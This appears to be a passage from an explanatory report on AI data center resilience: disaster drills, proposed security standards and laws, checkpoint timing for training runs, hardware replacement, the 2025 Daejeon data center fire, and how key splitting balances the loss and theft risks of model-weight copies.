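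Switching off a whole site tests the staff and customers as well as the machines. The shutdown should last at least a working day, since some faults appear only when daily demand peaks. Yandex had practiced losing one site, but Ukraine later hit three, so an operator that expects attacks by a state should also rehearse losing several. It can't switch off its entire business to do this, but it can give a team some empty servers and the off-site backups and time how long they take to restore an important service.

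### Standards and legal duties

Operators could compare their results more easily if they all used one standard. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes developing one in phases. The first phase would record current best practice, and later phases would add enough protection to stop attacks by sophisticated states. Governments could then require a certain level of security under the standard when they buy computing or permit chip exports, and companies could use the standard to reassure insurers and customers.

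IAPS suggests that the US standards agency NIST should lead the work. The agency's 2026 draft analysis could be a start, although it covers only the computing. The phased approach would let ordinary operators use the first version without waiting for solutions to the hardest problems. Security features are cheaper to design into a building than to add later, so a standard that arrives after the current construction boom would be much less useful.

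The SL5 draft instead starts with the most capable attackers and the measures that take years to prepare. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

Version 0.1 of the draft lists availability among its aims but sets no requirements for backup power, cooling capacity, fire protection or resistance to explosions. It mentions power mainly because someone could read secrets from the power line, and ducts and pipes mainly because they make holes in the secure wall. It also does not specify how far separate protected areas may share power, cooling and fire suppression. A site could therefore meet every requirement written out in the draft and still stop working if a single cable were cut.

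Thiergart and colleagues say that their list is incomplete because SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards. They plan to map these controls in later versions. The NIST catalog they build on covers emergency power, fire and recovery planning, but it is general and doesn't specify how long the pumps must keep running for a 100-kilowatt rack. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. For availability, a test in which an outside inspector watches the operator cut the power would be more convincing than self-certification.

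The United Kingdom classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought them more government support but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add duties for data centers with at least 1 megawatt of IT power, or at least 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own computing, and would make the communications regulator Ofcom responsible for them, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The bill's definition of a data center service includes power, cooling and security systems, so Ofcom's role could cover equipment failures, such as a broken chiller, as well as stolen passwords.

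In August 2026 the government was also considering a ban on buying from risky suppliers, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026). The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the bill was still before Parliament on November 28, when Business Quarter published *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Like the European Union's NIS2 Directive, the UK's cyber security bill covers data centers, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. NIS2 already requires medium-sized and large data center providers to manage physical as well as digital risks, plan for backups and disaster recovery, and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a serious incident. It doesn't specify how many generators they need or how thick their walls must be.

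Singapore passed a data center law in October 2026. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need licenses, and the regulator can fine companies up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10 percent of their turnover in the country, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026).

The United States relies more on advice. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026) reports that the FBI has increased its contacts with data center owners, and that experts at a House subcommittee hearing urged the federal government to take the possible effects of an attack more seriously. IAPS wants the planned federal rule on reporting cyber incidents to cover AI data centers. It notes that OpenAI did not report a significant 2023 breach to the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. If companies also shared near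 misses, others could add those cases to their own drills.

None of these laws guarantees that a site will keep running. A customer should still ask for the date and results of the last full-load power test, and for the longest time the site has run without grid power.

### Restarting a training run

A training run recovers by loading its latest checkpoint and repeating the work done since. If it saves too rarely, each failure wastes a lot of work. If it saves too often, the saving itself takes up the time. The lost share of time is roughly:

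lost share = saving time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)

The second part contains a 2 because a random failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

best interval = √(2 × saving time × mean time between failures)

If saving takes 5 minutes and the run fails once every 24 hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 1,440) = 120 minutes. The run then loses about an hour of work with each failure, plus the time it takes to restart.

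| Saving time | Mean time between failures | Best interval | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24 hours | 2 hours | 8 percent |
| 5 minutes | 3 hours | 42 minutes | 24 percent |
| 30 seconds | 3 hours | 13 minutes | 7 percent |

Faster saving can therefore make up for much less reliable hardware. One way to save faster is to copy the run's state into the memory of other machines first, then write it to drives while training continues. The formula no longer holds if failures come almost as often as saves. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, a chip failed every 26 seconds, and a run that had to stop for each failure would never complete a 5-minute save.

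A saboteur who knew the checkpoint schedule could attack just before a save and destroy two hours of work, instead of the one hour lost on average to a random failure. Destroying the checkpoints as well would do far more damage, so some have to be stored at another site. With common training methods, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per weight, because the software also stores running averages that it uses to adjust each weight. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights is therefore about 14 terabytes. Sending it to another site would take about three hours over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, but three and a half years under a 1-megabit-per-second cap like those discussed for weight enclaves.

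An operator with such a cap would have to send encrypted drives by courier. If a drive leaves every day, destroying the site sets training back by about a day, provided the attackers don't get the drive too.

Older checkpoints allow recovery from corruption that nobody notices at first. The operator might keep every checkpoint for two days, one a day for a month, and one a week after that. For a six-month run, this comes to about 74 checkpoints, or a little over 1,000 terabytes. The people who run the training shouldn't be able to delete the older ones, since an attacker with a stolen administrator password could otherwise delete every checkpoint.

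The operator also needs to save the software version and the run's position in the training data, or the run may not resume correctly. Staff can test a checkpoint by loading it on different machines, repeating a few steps and comparing the results with the original record. This test can confirm that the file works, but it can't rule out that the model had been trained on poisoned data before the checkpoint was saved.

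### Replacing chips, transformers and buildings

A checkpoint is useful only if there are chips to load it onto. The 300-megawatt commercial site from the earlier example has roughly 140,000 chips. If each fails about once a year, as in Google's simulation, the site needs about 380 replacements a day, and a two-week stock of spares is about 5,400 chips. A fire in one 10-megawatt hall would destroy nearly that many, so spares kept for routine failures can't replace much more than a single hall.

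| Loss | Likely recovery time | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| A few chips | Hours or days | Spares on site |
| Thousands of chips | Probably months, depending on the manufacturer's other orders | Reserved capacity at another site |
| A large transformer | Two to three years if ordered after the attack | A spare stored at a safe distance |
| A building | A year or two | A second site that already exists |

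These waits overlap if the operator orders everything at once, so the slowest item determines the reopening date. A company might rebuild its halls in 18 months and then wait another year for a transformer. Insurance can pay for the rebuilding and the transformer, but it can't get the transformer delivered sooner.

Older or slower chips may be easier to find, so operators should check in advance whether their models run on them. An inference service could switch to a smaller model until the new chips arrive. A training run designed for one type of chip may need weeks of engineering before it works on another.

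### The fire in Daejeon

A 2025 fire in South Korea showed the difference between having a backup and having a second site that can take over. The fire started on September 26 while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries at the Daejeon data center of the National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for the national government. The workers had not properly cut the power, and nobody had supervised them adequately, according to Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구*. Police referred 19 people to prosecutors, including the agency's head.

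The building was a converted telephone exchange. The batteries were only 60 centimeters from the servers, and the partitions between the power and server rooms were inadequate, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours and destroyed 96 systems. Hundreds of other systems at the site also stopped, including postal services and mobile identity cards, and families had trouble booking cremations.

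| Time since the fire | Systems restored |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 73 of 647 |
| 21 days | 357 of 709 |
| 95 days | All 709 |

The first figure comes from Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. The second and third come from Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* and *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*, respectively. Officials raised their count of affected systems in the meantime.

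Recovery was slow even though 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had data backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), citing data obtained by a member of parliament, reported that none of the 96 had standby servers elsewhere that could take over, and that only 28 of the center's 647 systems did.

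The 96th system was G-Drive, where about 191,000 officials in 74 agencies stored their work files. It had no external backup, and the fire destroyed 858 terabytes. The agency said G-Drive's large, slow storage made external backup impossible. But a 10-gigabit-per-second link could have copied 858 terabytes in about eight days, and later backups would have needed to copy only the changes. The storage may have been too slow for that, in which case the agency had bought a system it couldn't back up externally. ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다"…정부, KT·삼성SDS·NHN '3축' 앞세워 개편 나서나* (2026) also reports that servers and backup equipment stood in the same space and that live copying to a remote site had not worked properly.

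A year later, the government had sorted its roughly 15,000 systems into four grades based on how a failure would affect people's lives, rather than mainly on the number of users, as before. The Korean journalist 김 reports the targets in *국정자원 대전센터 2030년 폐쇄…정부 정보시스템 재해복구체계 전면 강화*.

| Grade | Recovery time | Live drill |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Within 1 hour | Every year |
| A2 | 3 to 12 hours | Every year |
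| A3 | 1 to 5 days | At least every three years |
| A4 | Within 3 weeks | Not specified |

In the yearly drills, staff have to move the service to the standby system, so they should discover a missing server or a broken copying process before the next fire. Only 76 systems are in the top grade, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*, and each will run at two data centers. That is about half a percent of the total, which keeps the cost manageable. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. The government plans to finish the paired systems for Daejeon in 2028 and those for its other centers in 2030.

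Inspectors also checked 1,459 public facilities and found 56 where the lithium batteries weren't properly separated from the other equipment. These inspections are cheap, and an AI data center has even more reason to do them because its batteries carry a much larger load.

An AI company can't easily copy the whole Korean approach, since standby chips for a large model cost as much as the chips in use. But it can grade its services the same way and use the standby chips for work that can wait. If the second site normally trains models, staff can save a checkpoint, pause the run and use those chips to serve hospitals or emergency services. The weights of the model those services rely on have to be at the second site already.

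Data centers that copy files live to a second site also need ordinary backups. If an attacker deletes or corrupts a file at the main site, the system may copy the change to the second site within seconds.

### More copies or fewer

Daejeon's officials needed more copies of their files, but the owner of a valuable AI model has to weigh that need against the risk of theft. Suppose each storage site has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its copy and a 1 percent chance of having it stolen, and all these events are independent. A second readable copy reduces the chance of losing everything from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, but raises the chance of theft from 1 percent to almost 2 percent. A third copy adds almost another percentage point of theft risk to protect against a loss that is already very unlikely.

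These figures don't hold in a war, when one enemy may attack all the storage sites at once. Keeping a copy abroad may then be worth the risk of weaker security and legal protection there.

Encryption removes much of the conflict for copies in storage. A thief who takes an encrypted drive gets nothing useful without the key, so the owner can keep copies in several places at little extra risk. But the owner then faces the same conflict over the key, because losing the only key has the same effect as destroying every copy, and each spare key is one more thing to steal. Changing the key after a theft doesn't protect the stolen copy, which still opens with the old key.

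The owner can divide the key into shares. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each custodian receives a different point on that line. Any two custodians can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. A custodian with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three or more custodians, the owner can use a curve of higher degree.

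The table uses the same 1 percent risks for each key or share.

| How the owner stores the key | Chance of losing it | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One complete key | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Two complete keys | 0.01 percent | 2 percent |
| Two shares, both needed | 2 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.03 percent | 0.03 percent |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.001 percent | 0.001 percent |

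With three shares, both risks fall to about a thirtieth of what they are with a single key. The risks are higher than this if the custodians share an office, a password manager or a boss who can order them all to cooperate. The custodians also have to combine their shares for a recovery, and whoever controls the computer they use can copy the key. It's safer to combine them inside hardware that uses the key without releasing it.

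Split keys don't protect the weights of a model while it is answering questions, because the accelerators need the weights in readable form. Running the model at several sites gives the fastest recovery but the most exposure to theft.

| | Encrypted copies, one key | Encrypted copies, split key | Running at several sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main site is lost | Load a copy onto other chips | Gather the custodians, then load a copy | Send users to another site |
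| Likely delay if chips are free | Hours | Hours to days | Seconds to minutes |
| What a thief needs | One drive and the key | One drive and enough shares | Access to the weakest site |

Under the SL5 draft, an intruder who takes over one weight enclave can't simply move to the next, because the enclaves have no direct network links. But the company has to pay for a full set of guards, shielding and trusted staff at every location, and for a courier whenever a new version of the model is too big for the cap.

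The number of running sites should therefore depend on how long users can wait. A company that uses its most sensitive model only for internal research can run it at one site, keep encrypted copies at two or three distant ones, and accept a few days without it. The commercial site's customers probably need a second running copy of any model that serves the public. They can serve the public with a smaller model, so that a thief who breaks into the second site doesn't get their best one.

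Staff also need to practice restoring from a split key, but each rehearsal with the real key exposes it. They can instead rehearse with a dummy model and a separate set of shares, which tests the travel, the hardware and the instructions. This doesn't show that the real shares are still readable, but each custodian can check their own share alone by having a device compute a short code from it and comparing that with the code recorded when the owner divided the key.
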